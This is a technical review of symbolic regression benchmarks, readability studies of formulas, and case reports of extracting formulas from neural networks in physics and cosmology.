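William La Cava and colleagues published SRBench, the main comparison of symbolic regression programs, in 2021. It compares 14 symbolic regression methods and 7 other machine-learning methods on 252 datasets. Of these datasets, 122 have no known true formula. SRBench calls them "black-box" problems, although they involve no trained model. The other 130 have known formulas, taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and a collection of differential equations.

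La Cava and colleagues reported formula size and R² on held-out data for problems without a known formula. For problems with a known formula, they also reported how often each method recovered it at four levels of added noise.

A returned formula counts as recovered if it differs from the true one only by an added constant or only by a constant factor. If the true formula is 3x², then both 3x² + 2 and 5x² count, but 5x² + 2 does not. SymPy, a computer algebra package, checks this by simplifying the difference and the ratio of the two formulas. No algorithm can decide equivalence in every case, so a correct formula can fail the check. Fitted constants must also be rounded first, because neither the difference nor the ratio of 2.9999998x² + x and 3x² + x is constant.

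Formula size was harder to standardise. According to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025), SRBench lets each method report its own measure of complexity, so the numbers can't be compared. The paper instead simplifies each formula with SymPy and counts the nodes.

Gao and colleagues point out that SRBench gives every method the operators that the known formulas need. Its recovery rates therefore measure how well a search works when someone has already chosen the right operators, but a person explaining a network may not know which operators are right.

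### The 2025 revision

Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, enlarged the benchmark to 25 methods but cut it to 24 datasets. To choose the twelve that have no known formula, the team dropped datasets on which every method, or linear regression alone, had an R² above 0.99, then sorted the rest into twelve groups and took one dataset from each. The other twelve come mostly from the history of science, including Kepler's planets and Hubble's galaxies. Each method could use one processor core for six hours of tuning and one hour of fitting, and ran 30 times per dataset with different random seeds.

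The benchmark plots how often each method reaches any given R² instead of giving a single ranking. The area under this curve is 1 for a method that always fits perfectly. The leading methods on the datasets without a known formula include Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD, which all use genetic programming. Most of the strong methods tune their constants numerically. No method was best on every dataset, and some that did poorly overall were best on one. The project's website still lists these results as current and recommends them over the 2021 tables. Two newer methods, GP-ELITE and Pantara, are due to be added in the next update.

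The curves use each method's best result from the 30 runs, so they overstate how well a single run usually does. A method that finds a good formula in only one run out of ten has a 96 percent chance of doing so at least once in 30 runs.

The historical datasets show how little a high R² can mean. For Kepler's third law, where the length of a planet's year grows as the 3/2 power of its distance from the sun, the printed formula is

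1.98·tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78.

The formula for the length of a planet's year contains a hyperbolic tangent, has ten nodes, and reaches an R² of 1.00 on data from six planets. The hyperbolic tangent levels off, so a reader would conclude that a planet's year has a maximum length, however far away the planet is. For Newton's law of gravitation, the printed formula has an R² of 0.90 and leaves out the distance between the two bodies. Aldeia and colleagues chose these formulas because they were closest to the true laws in accuracy and size, a criterion that doesn't require a similar form.

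The one physical law counted as recovered is Henrietta Leavitt's relation between a pulsating star's brightness and its period P. The formula is −0.94·log P, and its listed size of 3 counts log P as a single variable. The data therefore probably already contained the logarithm, and the method only had to find a straight line.

Data preparation may explain some of the failures. Aldeia and colleagues standardised every dataset, which normally means subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This turns a short law such as a^1.5 into a longer one with several extra constants. Fitting in the original units is better for finding a formula that a physicist would recognise.

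The 2025 edition also no longer simplifies formulas before counting nodes, because SymPy's simplification is unreliable and sometimes makes formulas longer. Its formula sizes are therefore not comparable with those from the 2021 edition.

In the newest claim on the 2021 problems, Gao and colleagues report that MorphingNet reached an R² above 0.999 on 96 to 97 percent of the known formulas at the three lower noise levels, compared with at most 88 percent for earlier methods. At the highest noise level, it reached 70 percent, compared with 68 percent for the best earlier method. They ran this comparison themselves, and the percentages measure accuracy rather than recovery. Good results on these problems may not carry over to other fields. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* cites a 2025 test on 28 cosmology datasets in which most of the twelve methods performed poorly.

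### Varying the primitives while holding the search fixed

SRBench compares search programs, so it can't show how changing the primitives affects the results. Miguel Nicolau and Alexandros Agapitos studied that question most directly in 2021, when they compared sets of primitives on 43 problems. They used two search systems and very large test sets, and measured how well the formulas predicted new data.

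Ordinary division fails when the denominator is zero, so Koza's "protected" division returns 1 instead. Nicolau and Agapitos's clearest result is that protected division and protected powers made predictions on new data worse, and they advise against using either. This is probably because protection covers only the exact point of failure. If no training point has a denominator near zero, the search does not penalize formulas that become enormous there.

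The analytic quotient, a/√(1 + b²), is a safer replacement for division because it is always defined. On average, adding it worked about as well as adding a sine, and adding both worked better still. But an explanation has to be readable as well as accurate. Counted as a primitive, the analytic quotient of a and b has three nodes, the same as a/b. Written out in ordinary operations, it has eight, and a reader has to understand all of them.

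*Symbolic Regression Algorithms with Built-in Linear Regression* (2017) compared the program GPTIPS with a version that had more primitives. On one benchmark, the larger set gave simpler and more accurate formulas. This can happen when a single new function replaces a long approximation, such as when exp(z) replaces a quadratic that approximates it. On another dataset, the methods compared had similar errors.

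A larger set of primitives can also hurt the search. *Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales* (2021) notes that formulas are easier to find when the set leaves out primitives they don't need. In the primitive-swap test by Abroshan and colleagues, a smaller set did better on some formulas. The studies above fit data rather than trained networks, so they are better evidence about searching than about which functions suit networks. But they show that the same search can return a shorter formula from a larger class, so adding primitives doesn't have to make the results less readable.

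### Several formulas with nearly the same score

Two runs can return different formulas with almost equal losses. The formulas may be the same function written in two ways. Their constants may also compensate for each other. In a·exp(x + b), for example, any a and b with the same value of a·exp(b) give the same output, so neither constant can be interpreted by itself. Two different functions may also nearly coincide over the sampled range, as the sine and the hyperbolic tangent did. And if two inputs are strongly correlated, a formula can often use either one.

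Running a second search program is one way to check a result. Kunjir and colleagues fitted the logarithm of the factorial with DSO and PyOperon, two programs that search in very different ways. Both recovered the main part of Stirling's formula, a classical approximation. They then searched for a correction to a more accurate version of the formula. DSO found the next two levels of the exact mathematical expansion, while PyOperon reduced the largest error by a factor of about 13,000 compared with the best classical formula. Agreement on the main part is good evidence for it, especially since the exact answer is known. No exact answer is known for a network, and two programs with the same primitives could agree on a wrong approximation.

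People who publish a symbolic explanation should report how stable it is. The strictest measure is the share of runs that return the same formula after simplification and rounding. A looser one compares only structure and ignores the values of constants, so 1.2x₁·exp(x₂) and 1.3x₁·exp(0.9x₂) can count as a match if the researcher treats a missing coefficient as 1. It also helps to report how often each input and each primitive appears. If all ten runs include x₁ but only four contain an exponential, readers can rely on the presence of x₁ much more than on that of the exponential. Comparing the formulas' outputs on the same inputs shows whether their differences in form affect predictions.

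The runs should vary one thing at a time. Changing only the search's random seed shows how much the formula depends on chance. Drawing new inputs and querying the network again shows whether it depends on the sampled inputs. Retraining the network shows whether the formula describes what training usually produces or only one particular network. PySR has a setting that makes every run give the same result. This is useful for reproducing a formula, but the identical results are not evidence that the formula is stable.

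When several formulas remain, one can often choose between two of them by querying the network at the input where they differ most, within the range the explanation is meant to cover. If they agree within the required tolerance throughout that range, fidelity gives no basis for choosing, and the report should include both.

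## Studies with human readers

Researchers who search for equations mostly equate interpretability with sparsity, meaning few terms, and often leave the definition implicit, according to *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025). To test whether sparse formulas are easier to read, studies can measure whether people can compute a formula's output, whether they can predict how the output changes with an input, and whether they say they find the formula readable.

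People can compute a formula's output, and even call the formula simple, without understanding how its output changes with its input. Anyone with a calculator can work out that sin(exp(x)) is 0.41 at x = 1. It is harder to see that raising x slightly lowers the output there but raises it at x = 0. Someone who can't see this may still call the formula simple because it is so short.

### A readability score learned from a quiz

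In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tested the first two abilities with an online quiz. They advertised it to students and staff at their institutions, on Twitter and on a Reddit forum for casual mathematics. The 334 respondents each answered eight multiple-choice questions. The questions came from 1,000 random formulas that used arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines.

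Half the questions asked for a formula's output, either as a number or as the matching graph. One asked for the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) at x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is about −1, so the answer is −41. The other half asked how a formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. One asked whether 5·√sin(x − 3.14) is bounded and always defined for x between −1 and 1. It is bounded but not always defined, because the sine is negative for most positive x and has no real square root there.

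Respondents also rated their confidence. Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas with the same structural counts and multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence. They then fitted a linear score to the 73 groups that had at least ten answers:

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4f − 4.5c.

Here ℓ is the number of nodes, n the number of operations, f the number of non-arithmetic operations (such as sine), and c the length of the longest chain of non-arithmetic operations applied directly to one another. A higher score means a more readable formula. The table gives the scores of two nine-node formulas.

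| | x·x·x + x·x | sin(cos(x·x + 3·x)) |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes, ℓ | 9 | 9 |
| Operations, n | 4 | 5 |
| Non-arithmetic operations, f | 0 | 2 |
| Longest chain, c | 0 | 2 |
| Score | 75.3 | 59.0 |

(If a sine of a cosine counts as one composition instead of two, the second score is 63.5.)

Nearly all of the difference comes from the functions and their nesting. Adding another variable to the polynomial adds two nodes and one operation, and lowers its score by only 0.9 points. The polynomial would need about 18 more variables, or 45 nodes in total, to score as low as the nested formula. It is hard to believe that a 45-node polynomial is as readable as sin(cos(x² + 3x)). The quiz did not test this, because its formula trees were at most four levels deep and so had at most 31 nodes. The score is best used for comparing short formulas.

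Even there the score is rough, with an R² of about 0.5 on groups left out of the fit. It also mixes ability with self-assessment, so a formula that everyone answered correctly but with the lowest confidence would get zero. The quiz contained no exponentials or logarithms, so applying the score to these functions assumes people find them about as hard as sines and square roots.

Virgolin and colleagues then replaced node count with their score in a genetic search on 13 datasets. They report more accurate formulas at the same position on the Pareto front, but formulas at the same position can differ in readability. On the airfoil dataset, near the accurate end of the front, the median share of unexplained variance fell from 59 to 52 percent, while the median formula grew from 5 nodes to 13 and was also less readable by the new score. They call the formulas arguably more interpretable, but did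 not ask readers to compare them.

### Time and accuracy

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high-school education. They analysed the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on synthetic data with two to five inputs. For the regression and the network, the page split the calculation into single steps with blanks to fill in.

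Participants first worked out whether the model would answer yes or no for a given input. Then one input changed slightly, and they had to give the new answer with no blanks provided for redoing the calculation.

| Percent correct | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77 | 77 | 64 |
| Logistic regression | 64 | 62 | 46 |
| Neural network | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 |

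With the network, people scored 54 percent on changed inputs, which is not distinguishable from guessing. With the logistic regression, they got more than a third of the answers wrong, even though the model is a weighted sum of at most five inputs put through 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and the arithmetic was laid out for them. That result should worry anyone who plans to show formulas to the public. People did much better with trees, which only require comparing a number with a threshold and following a branch.

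Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to get each answer. One of their example trees needs 17 operations for one input and 32 for another that takes a longer path. Participants took longer when the count was higher, as the team had predicted before the study. Slack and colleagues also report in their abstract that accuracy falls as the count rises, but their plots show this clearly only for trees. The regressions and networks covered narrow ranges of operation counts that didn't overlap, so the study can't separate the effect of the count from that of model type. In earlier experiments with 900 participants, Isaac Lage and colleagues also found that more complex rules slowed people down, but they found no significant effect on accuracy.

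The number of operations needed to evaluate an ordinary formula hardly depends on the input and rises with the formula's size. These results therefore give some support to using node count to predict how long a hand calculation takes. They are much weaker evidence that people understand shorter formulas better.

### Predicting a model and noticing its errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 laypeople, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Participants had a model with either two or eight inputs, and some saw its coefficients while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, for nearly all of them, the same predictions, so differences in behavior came from how the model was presented.

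In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-input formula, with $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, guessed best. Those who saw all eight coefficients guessed worst, even compared with those who saw no formula. The team had not planned this last comparison, but the result appeared in both experiments. It suggests that a formula with too many terms can be worse than none, at least for lay readers. Eight coefficients is not many for a symbolic surrogate, since some of Symbolic Pursuit's formulas have dozens.

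Seeing the short formula didn't lead people to follow the model more closely, although they would have done better on typical apartments by accepting its predictions.

The team also tested whether people notice a bad prediction. They invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected this error less than people who didn't. In the third, where everyone wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a message that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distract readers from the apartment. If so, readers of a symbolic explanation should make their own estimate first, and the software should flag unusual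 inputs.

These errors were about apartments, and participants saw the model's own coefficients. The experiments therefore didn't test whether people notice where a symbolic surrogate misdescribes its network.

### What readers say they prefer

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, collected opinions instead of quiz answers. Each of 61 engineering students in Italy and Sweden repeatedly clicked on whichever of two formulas they found more interpretable while a genetic search ran for about ten minutes. A small neural network learned to predict each student's preferences from six counts of a formula's features, including size, constants and nesting, and steered the search towards formulas the student would like.

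Afterwards, the team had each student's network rank about 9,000 formulas. The rankings from two students' networks differed by 0.13 on average, on a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 is the difference expected from random order. Some pairs differed much more. The networks' rankings differed from those of the 2020 score by about 0.20 and from ranking by node count by about 0.25.

The set-up probably made the students look more alike than they were. Every network learned the 2020 score before training on any clicks, and the screen showed each formula's size next to it. The students also didn't know what the variables stood for, so they could only judge how a formula looked.

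At the end, each student compared formulas from their own search with about equally accurate ones from searches that used the 2020 score or node count. The choice of measure made no difference for the simplest formulas. For more complex formulas on the Boston data, students preferred the personalised ones to those chosen by node count by about 20 percent. On the German credit data, they preferred the ones chosen by node count by about 7 percent. The printed formulas for German credit are mostly sums and differences, with no logarithms. Node count may be a sufficient measure of readability when a function class produces little except sums.

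### Language models as judges

Experiments with people are slow, so some researchers ask language models to rate formulas instead. Rezaei and Krishnan (2026), in *From Residuals to Reasons*, provide the closest thing to a comparison of function classes. In their method, MARICL, language models look at the examples a simple predictor gets most wrong and write a short correction formula. One such formula, for protein production, is

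0.5·NAD·spermidine + 0.5·folinic acid/(0.5 + folinic acid).

Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) rated the readability of 40 corrections from each of five methods, without being told which method had produced each one. Readability meant whether someone who knows the field could restate the formula in one sentence.

| Source of the correction | Average readability, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
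| MARICL | 4.3 |
| Additive curves with pairwise terms | 3.2 |
| Pairwise interactions | 2.4 |
| PySR | 1.9 |
| Neural network | 1.4 |

This ranking puts curves well above free-form formulas, but it is weak evidence about either class. The judges read a text description of each curve instead of looking at a plot, which removes the main advantage of curves. MARICL's formulas came with explanations written by a language model, which language-model judges may favor. PySR scored low because it returned deeply nested expressions in this test, and a limit on nesting might have changed its score.

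Two people who were not experts in the fields then rated a larger set. They gave MARICL's corrections an average of 4.1 for readability, and their preferences between methods matched the judges' in 196 of 230 cases, or 85 percent. If both sides chose MARICL 92 percent of the time, they would agree about that often by chance. Rezaei and Krishnan report human averages only for their own method, so readers can't check whether people would rank the other four in the same order as the judges did.

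One of their tests separates readability from correctness. They shuffled the names of the inputs, so that "NAD" might refer to another chemical, and MARICL still produced confident explanations. The judges' average plausibility rating fell from 3.9 to 2.4, but their average readability rating fell only from 4.3 to 4.2. In a larger sample of 100 such corrections, the two people flagged 80 as inconsistent with the true inputs, while the individual judges flagged between 55 and 69.

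Studies of related tasks suggest that how well language models agree with people depends on the question. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared a language model's assessments of proposed scientific laws with those of five experts. Agreement, measured by κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.82 on whether a law was valid and 0.84 on how close its structure was, similar to the agreement between experts. For the readability of prose, *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) found rank correlations between language models and people of 0.43 to 0.73 across five datasets. Most of the other measures tested did worse, but these correlations still leave plenty of disagreement. The higher agreement on scientific laws is weak evidence about readability, because judging whether a formula is valid is a different task from judging whether a nurse could use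 it.

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, use language models to put formulas into words. One model describes a formula and a second tries to rebuild it from the description. The description passes if the two formulas' outputs differ by at most 2 percent of the target's standard deviation at each of 200 sampled points. In 250 runs, 84 percent passed, typically at the second of five levels of detail, which requires only each term and the direction of its effect. Directions don't determine coefficients, so many of the passing descriptions must have included the coefficients too. A reader may find such a description no easier than the formula. The test checks whether the descriptions are accurate, and Mayrhuber and colleagues leave to future work whether the descriptions help experts.

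### Readers from different fields

Alaa and van der Schaar's claim that physicists can read Bessel functions is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it. Respondents to the 2020 quiz were asked about their expertise, but there were too few of them, and their expertise was too unevenly spread, to analyse the results by expertise. The 2021 study used only engineering students.

Recent studies that do include experts compare other things. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) gave energy experts two interfaces to a symbolic regression model, first a dashboard and then a conversational assistant. Everyone used them in that order, so practice may have improved the results for the assistant. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) asked 24 AI specialists to interpret descriptions of features inside language models, some written in a structured, rule-like notation. The study was qualitative and examined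 how the format shapes understanding. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 25 people, from novices to experts, on additive models. Participants estimated each input's contribution and predicted the effect of changing an input. These tasks are well suited to comparing plots, but the new models always came first, after a warm-up, and the older GA²M appeared on only one dataset.

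Familiarity probably matters for ordinary functions too. A biochemist will recognise x/(0.5 + x) as a saturation curve with half its maximum effect at x = 0.5, while someone else may have to plot it. The 2020 score can't reflect this, because it counts non-arithmetic operations without distinguishing between them. The personalised networks can't either, because they could learn that a student dislikes nesting, but not that the student is comfortable with logarithms and confused by arctangents.

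No fixed function class is equally readable for everyone, and a tool's default primitives may suit its developers better than its users. The simplest remedy is to ask the intended readers which functions they use at work, then check their understanding with a few questions about what a function outputs and how the output changes with the input. Their answers can be used to set PySR's complexity weights. When an explanation has readers in two fields, the same fitted function can be shown as a formula to one group and as a plot to the other.

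### Comparisons that are still missing

No published experiment appears to have given readers a G-function formula, a formula in elementary functions and a set of plots for the same network. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar use worked examples to support the advantages they claim for plotted curves, and Crabbe and colleagues do the same for their G-functions. Nobody seems to have tested how exponentials, logarithms and special functions affect comprehension either, although these functions most clearly distinguish one class from another.

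A useful experiment would compare explanations of equal fidelity, assign them at random to people who work in the relevant field, and record time and accuracy. Readers should predict the network's output as well as the formula's, including on inputs where the two disagree. Otherwise, an explanation that is easy to follow but wrong would score best.

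## Case reports from science and medicine

The best-known formulas taken from neural networks come from physics, and most of them describe only a part of a network. Researchers build a large network out of smaller ones, give each small network one job in the problem, and fit a formula to one of them at a time. This approach, component-wise distillation, has four steps:

1. Design a network whose parts match the structure of the problem.
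2. Train the whole network on data.
3. Run data through it and record the inputs and outputs of one part.
4. Fit a formula to that record.

### Why splitting the network shortens the search

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, illustrate the saving with an invented problem. A number z depends on 100 time steps, with five measurements at each step:

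z = ( Σⱼ [exp(xⱼ₃) + cos(2xⱼ₁)] )², with j running from 1 to 100.

An ordinary search would have to handle 500 inputs. If we instead train a network of the form f(Σⱼ g(xⱼ)), where f and g are small networks, then g has five inputs and f has one.

Suppose a search must try a billion formulas to find each of two functions, f and g. Searching for both at once means trying all 10¹⁸ pairs, which would take about 30,000 years at a million trials per second. Fitting them separately takes two billion trials, or about half an hour at the same rate. In general, N candidates for each function give N² pairs but only 2N separate trials.

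The count overstates the saving a little, because genetic programming can build on a partly correct formula instead of trying every pair. The saving also depends on whether the network has learned f and g in separate parts. *SymTorch* warns that a network without a suitable structure may split one function across several parts, so that no single part has a short formula.

### Force laws from simulated particles

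Cranmer and colleagues tested the approach on simulated particles that push or pull on each other. They trained a graph network, which treats a system as objects with connections between them, to predict each particle's acceleration. For every pair of particles, a small network called the edge model takes the properties of both, such as position, mass and charge, and returns a list of numbers called the message. The graph network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second small network, the node model, turns the total into an acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure. Each pair of particles has a force, the forces on a particle add up, and dividing the total by the particle's mass gives its acceleration.

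The training data contain no forces, but Cranmer and colleagues argue that the messages should still turn out to be forces. Their argument leaves mass aside and assumes that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. With one neighbour, the node model must turn a message into a force. With two, it must turn the sum of two messages into the sum of two forces, so it must be linear in the message. If the message has as many components as the force (two in a plane, three in space), this linear map is invertible, and the message is the force measured along different axes. With 100 components, the messages can also contain a lot of information that the node model ignores.

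They therefore compared several ways of keeping the messages small. One allowed only as many components as the force has. Another was a sparsity penalty, which adds 0.01 times the absolute size of the messages to the training error and pushes components that don't help prediction towards zero. It works without knowing the right number of components in advance. A third method, a penalty called KL, pushes unneeded components towards pure random noise. *SymTorch* repeated the comparison in two dimensions and added pruning, which switches off the least variable components during training.

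| Message | Cranmer and colleagues: laws recovered in 8 simulations | *SymTorch*: correct forms among 8 message components |
|---|---|---|
| 100 components, no penalty | 0 | 4 |
| As many components as the force | 8 | 8 |
| 100 components, sparsity penalty | 6 | 6 |
| 100 components, KL penalty | 4 | 4 |
| Pruned during training | not tested | 8 |

(The counts in the last column include components with a small extra constant or with one direction missing.)

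The sparsity penalty failed on electric charges in 2020, in both two and three dimensions. The messages had almost no linear relation to the true forces (R² below 0.01). But the network predicted about as well as the one with the right number of components, which did learn the forces. A researcher therefore can't tell from prediction error whether a part has learned something readable. The KL penalty worked for forces that fall as 1/r and failed for 1/r² in the first study, but did the reverse in the second.

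Pruning has the best record among the methods that start with 100 components. *SymTorch* says pruning has the advantage of not requiring the system's dimension to be known, but also describes it as removing components until their number matches that dimension. It is unclear how the pruning schedule's stopping point would be chosen for a system whose dimension is unknown.

For particles joined by springs in a plane, one component of the message was

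1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles and r is the straight-line distance. Apart from rounding and the tiny constant, this is (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). The simulated spring force is 2(1 − 1/r) times the displacement (Δx, Δy), so the formula gives the correct force along one slanted direction. A reader who didn't expect the slant might look for a meaning in 0.60 and 1.36, but they only reflect the axes that the network happened to settle on.

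The formulas for gravity-like laws often omit the mass of the particle being pulled. *SymTorch* explains that the edge model can learn accelerations instead of forces, so the node model doesn't need to divide by mass. Both versions predict the same motion, so a formula for one part has to be read together with what the next part does.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem whose answer they didn't know. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how dense the surroundings of a halo are from the masses, positions and velocities of the halos nearby. Their data came from one snapshot of a simulated universe with 215,854 halos. With the sparsity penalty, only one of the 100 message components carried any information. The fitted formulas for the two parts combine into

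δ = −0.156 + e/(3.80 + 0.0809M), where e = Σⱼ (0.438 + Mⱼ)/(7.06 + (15.5dⱼ)^20.3).

Here δ is the excess density relative to the average, M is the halo's own mass, and Mⱼ and dⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbour. The mean absolute error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula.

Cranmer and colleagues read the sum as giving nearer halos more weight, but the exponent of 20.3 makes the weight drop much more sharply than that suggests. A neighbour 10 percent inside a certain radius has 89 percent of its full weight, and one 10 percent outside it has 13 percent. In effect, the formula adds up the neighbours within that radius, as the hand-designed formula does. The hand-designed formula has a fixed radius of 20 units and three fitted constants, while the new one has a fitted radius and seven constants. Fitting the radius in the old formula too would have shown how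 much the new form contributes.

The two formulas also differ in the effect of the halo's own mass. With the neighbours held fixed, a larger mass raises the predicted density in the hand-designed formula and lowers it in the new one. Anyone can see this from the signs, which is a benefit of having a formula. Cranmer and colleagues leave explaining such differences to later work.

To check the result, they removed the 20 percent of halos in the densest surroundings, trained a new network on the rest, and extracted a formula again. The new formula had the same form and similar constants.

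| Mean absolute error | Halos used for training | Densest halos, held out |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

A second network yielded the same form, which is better evidence than most papers offer, and the formula extrapolates much better than the network does. It is less successful as an explanation of the network, because their errors on the held-out halos imply that their predictions differ by at least 0.053 on average, more than half of the formula's own error. The result is a candidate law about simulated halos, and it remains to be tested on other simulations and real halos.

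### Swapping a formula into a network

*SymTorch* turns this procedure into software for networks written in PyTorch, a common programming library. The user puts a wrapper around any part of a network, and the wrapper records that part's inputs and outputs as data passes through. PySR then searches for a separate formula for each output. The user picks one from the Pareto front or accepts PySR's choice, and the program replaces the original part with the formula. The rest of the network can then keep training to compensate for the formula's errors, which helps prediction but changes the network that the formula was supposed to explain.

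The networks given only ten data points and a known equation were physics-informed, meaning that their training error included a penalty for violating the equation. The table shows the formulas PySR fitted to the trained networks, where x is position and t is time.

| System | True solution | Formula found |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | sin(3.142x)·exp(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x)·exp(−1.981t) |
| Vibrating string | sin(3.142x)·cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x)·cos(2.105t) |
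| Damped spring | 1.005·exp(−2t)·cos(19.90t − 0.100) | exp(−2.000t)·cos(19.625t) |

These are excellent matches, but the ten points supplied only part of the information behind them. For the rod, training also used the heat equation, the starting temperatures and the temperatures at both ends. Together these determine the solution except for one constant, the rate at which heat spreads.

The experimenters also knew the true solutions when they chose the function class, so someone who didn't know them would have needed another way to choose. They added the cosine to the default primitives for the string and the spring, whose solutions contain one. All three formulas have a complexity of 13 on the paper's scale, the same as the true solutions for the rod and the string. A formula of that size can't include the spring's small phase shift of 0.100, which is probably why the spring's formula lacks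 it.

### The choice of variables

In the particle experiments, both teams gave the searches Δx, Δy and r rather than raw positions. The distance between two particles then takes one node in a formula, r, instead of the twelve needed for √((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)²). *SymTorch* even added 0.01 to r because the simulation did the same.

Cranmer and colleagues also ran a search directly on the data for six particles, without a network, and got only poor fits. They conclude that the network is essential. But the formula they report from this test uses raw coordinates such as y₄ and x₁, so the choice of variables may have contributed as much to the failure as the lack of a network.

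The law for charges was easier to recover when the same particles were described by energy instead of force. The energy of a pair is one number, so there are no axes to mix. A graph network built around energies gave 0.0019·q₁q₂/r, the correct law for two charges q₁ and q₂ a distance r apart, plus terms that don't affect the motion. The sparsity penalty had failed on this system when the network used forces.

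The Lorenz experiment, in which the formulas predicted new trajectories better than the network did, shows the effect of variables most clearly. The Lorenz equations are

ẋ = 10(y − x), ẏ = x(28 − z) − y, ż = xy − 2.7z,

where a dot means a rate of change. With addition, subtraction and multiplication as primitives, the right-hand sides have 5, 7 and 7 nodes. The network saw only ten mixtures of x, y and z, and compressed them into three variables of its own, h₀, h₁ and h₂. Using the same primitives, PySR returned this formula for the rate of change of h₀:

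(11.59 − 0.14h₂)(h₂ − h₀) + (0.82h₁ + 4.16)(0.50h₂ + 0.61h₀ + h₁ + 7.09) − 34.48.

The expression has 29 nodes and nine terms when multiplied out, while no Lorenz equation has more than three terms. Allowing more functions wouldn't have shortened it much, because most of its length comes from the mixing of the variables. Accurate prediction didn't require the network to recover x, y and z themselves, since any three independent mixtures of them allow equally good predictions.

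The mixing can't explain the cubic terms, such as h₁h₂², in the formulas for h₁ and h₂. Replacing variables by weighted sums turns a quadratic formula into another quadratic one, so the cubic terms must come from errors in the network or in the search. *SymTorch* acknowledges that the network captured the dynamics only approximately. Its check was that the formulas trace the two-lobed Lorenz shape after a change of coordinates. The experimenters knew the true mixture, so they could also have applied a stricter test by converting the formulas back to x, y and z and comparing the coefficients.

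An older method, published by Kathleen Champion and colleagues in 2019, learns the variables and the equations together. It penalises equations with many terms, which favours variables that make the equations short. However, the user must fix a library of possible terms beforehand.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

In the graph networks, researchers had built in the idea that pairs of objects interact and that the effects add up. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried a transformer, which has no such structure. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the next positions of the planets, and it did so with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, and used PySR to describe its predictions in terms of the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. Newton's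 law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². For five samples of solar systems, PySR returned:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. As a control, they ran the same procedure on a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and PySR recovered Newton's law every time. So the search can find the law when the predictions follow it closely.

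The formulas are still poor evidence about what the transformer computes. Three of the five don't contain the distance. The second always lies between 0.54 and 1, while distance alone makes the true force vary more than ten-thousandfold across these solar systems. Planets in the simulation have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, so if masses are measured in units of the sun's mass, either the second or the fifth formula is practically constant, whichever of m₁ and m₂ stands for the planet. A search might return formulas like these when it finds no pattern it can express. Slightly different data could then produce a completely different formula, even if the "law" inside the network stayed the same.

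The transformer also lacked the masses, which the control model was given. It had only the positions and two labelled force values from each test system. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its positions give almost no information about that mass, because a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same orbit around a sun. If the transformer's predictions depended on anything other than m₁, m₂ and r, such as the shape of the orbit, no formula in those three variables could describe them, whatever primitives it used.

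There is better evidence than the formulas that the transformer failed. Its force predictions for our own solar system were visibly wrong. Vafa and colleagues also retrained it on 100 small artificial tasks, each based on a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the transformer had organised its knowledge around those quantities, it should have treated systems with similar values alike, but it mostly didn't. The task results were also poor for pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does reveal something about the masses. Vafa and colleagues call the formula for those pairs, m₁·exp(−r), nonsensical, but it looks more like a crude approximation because it rises with one mass and falls with distance.

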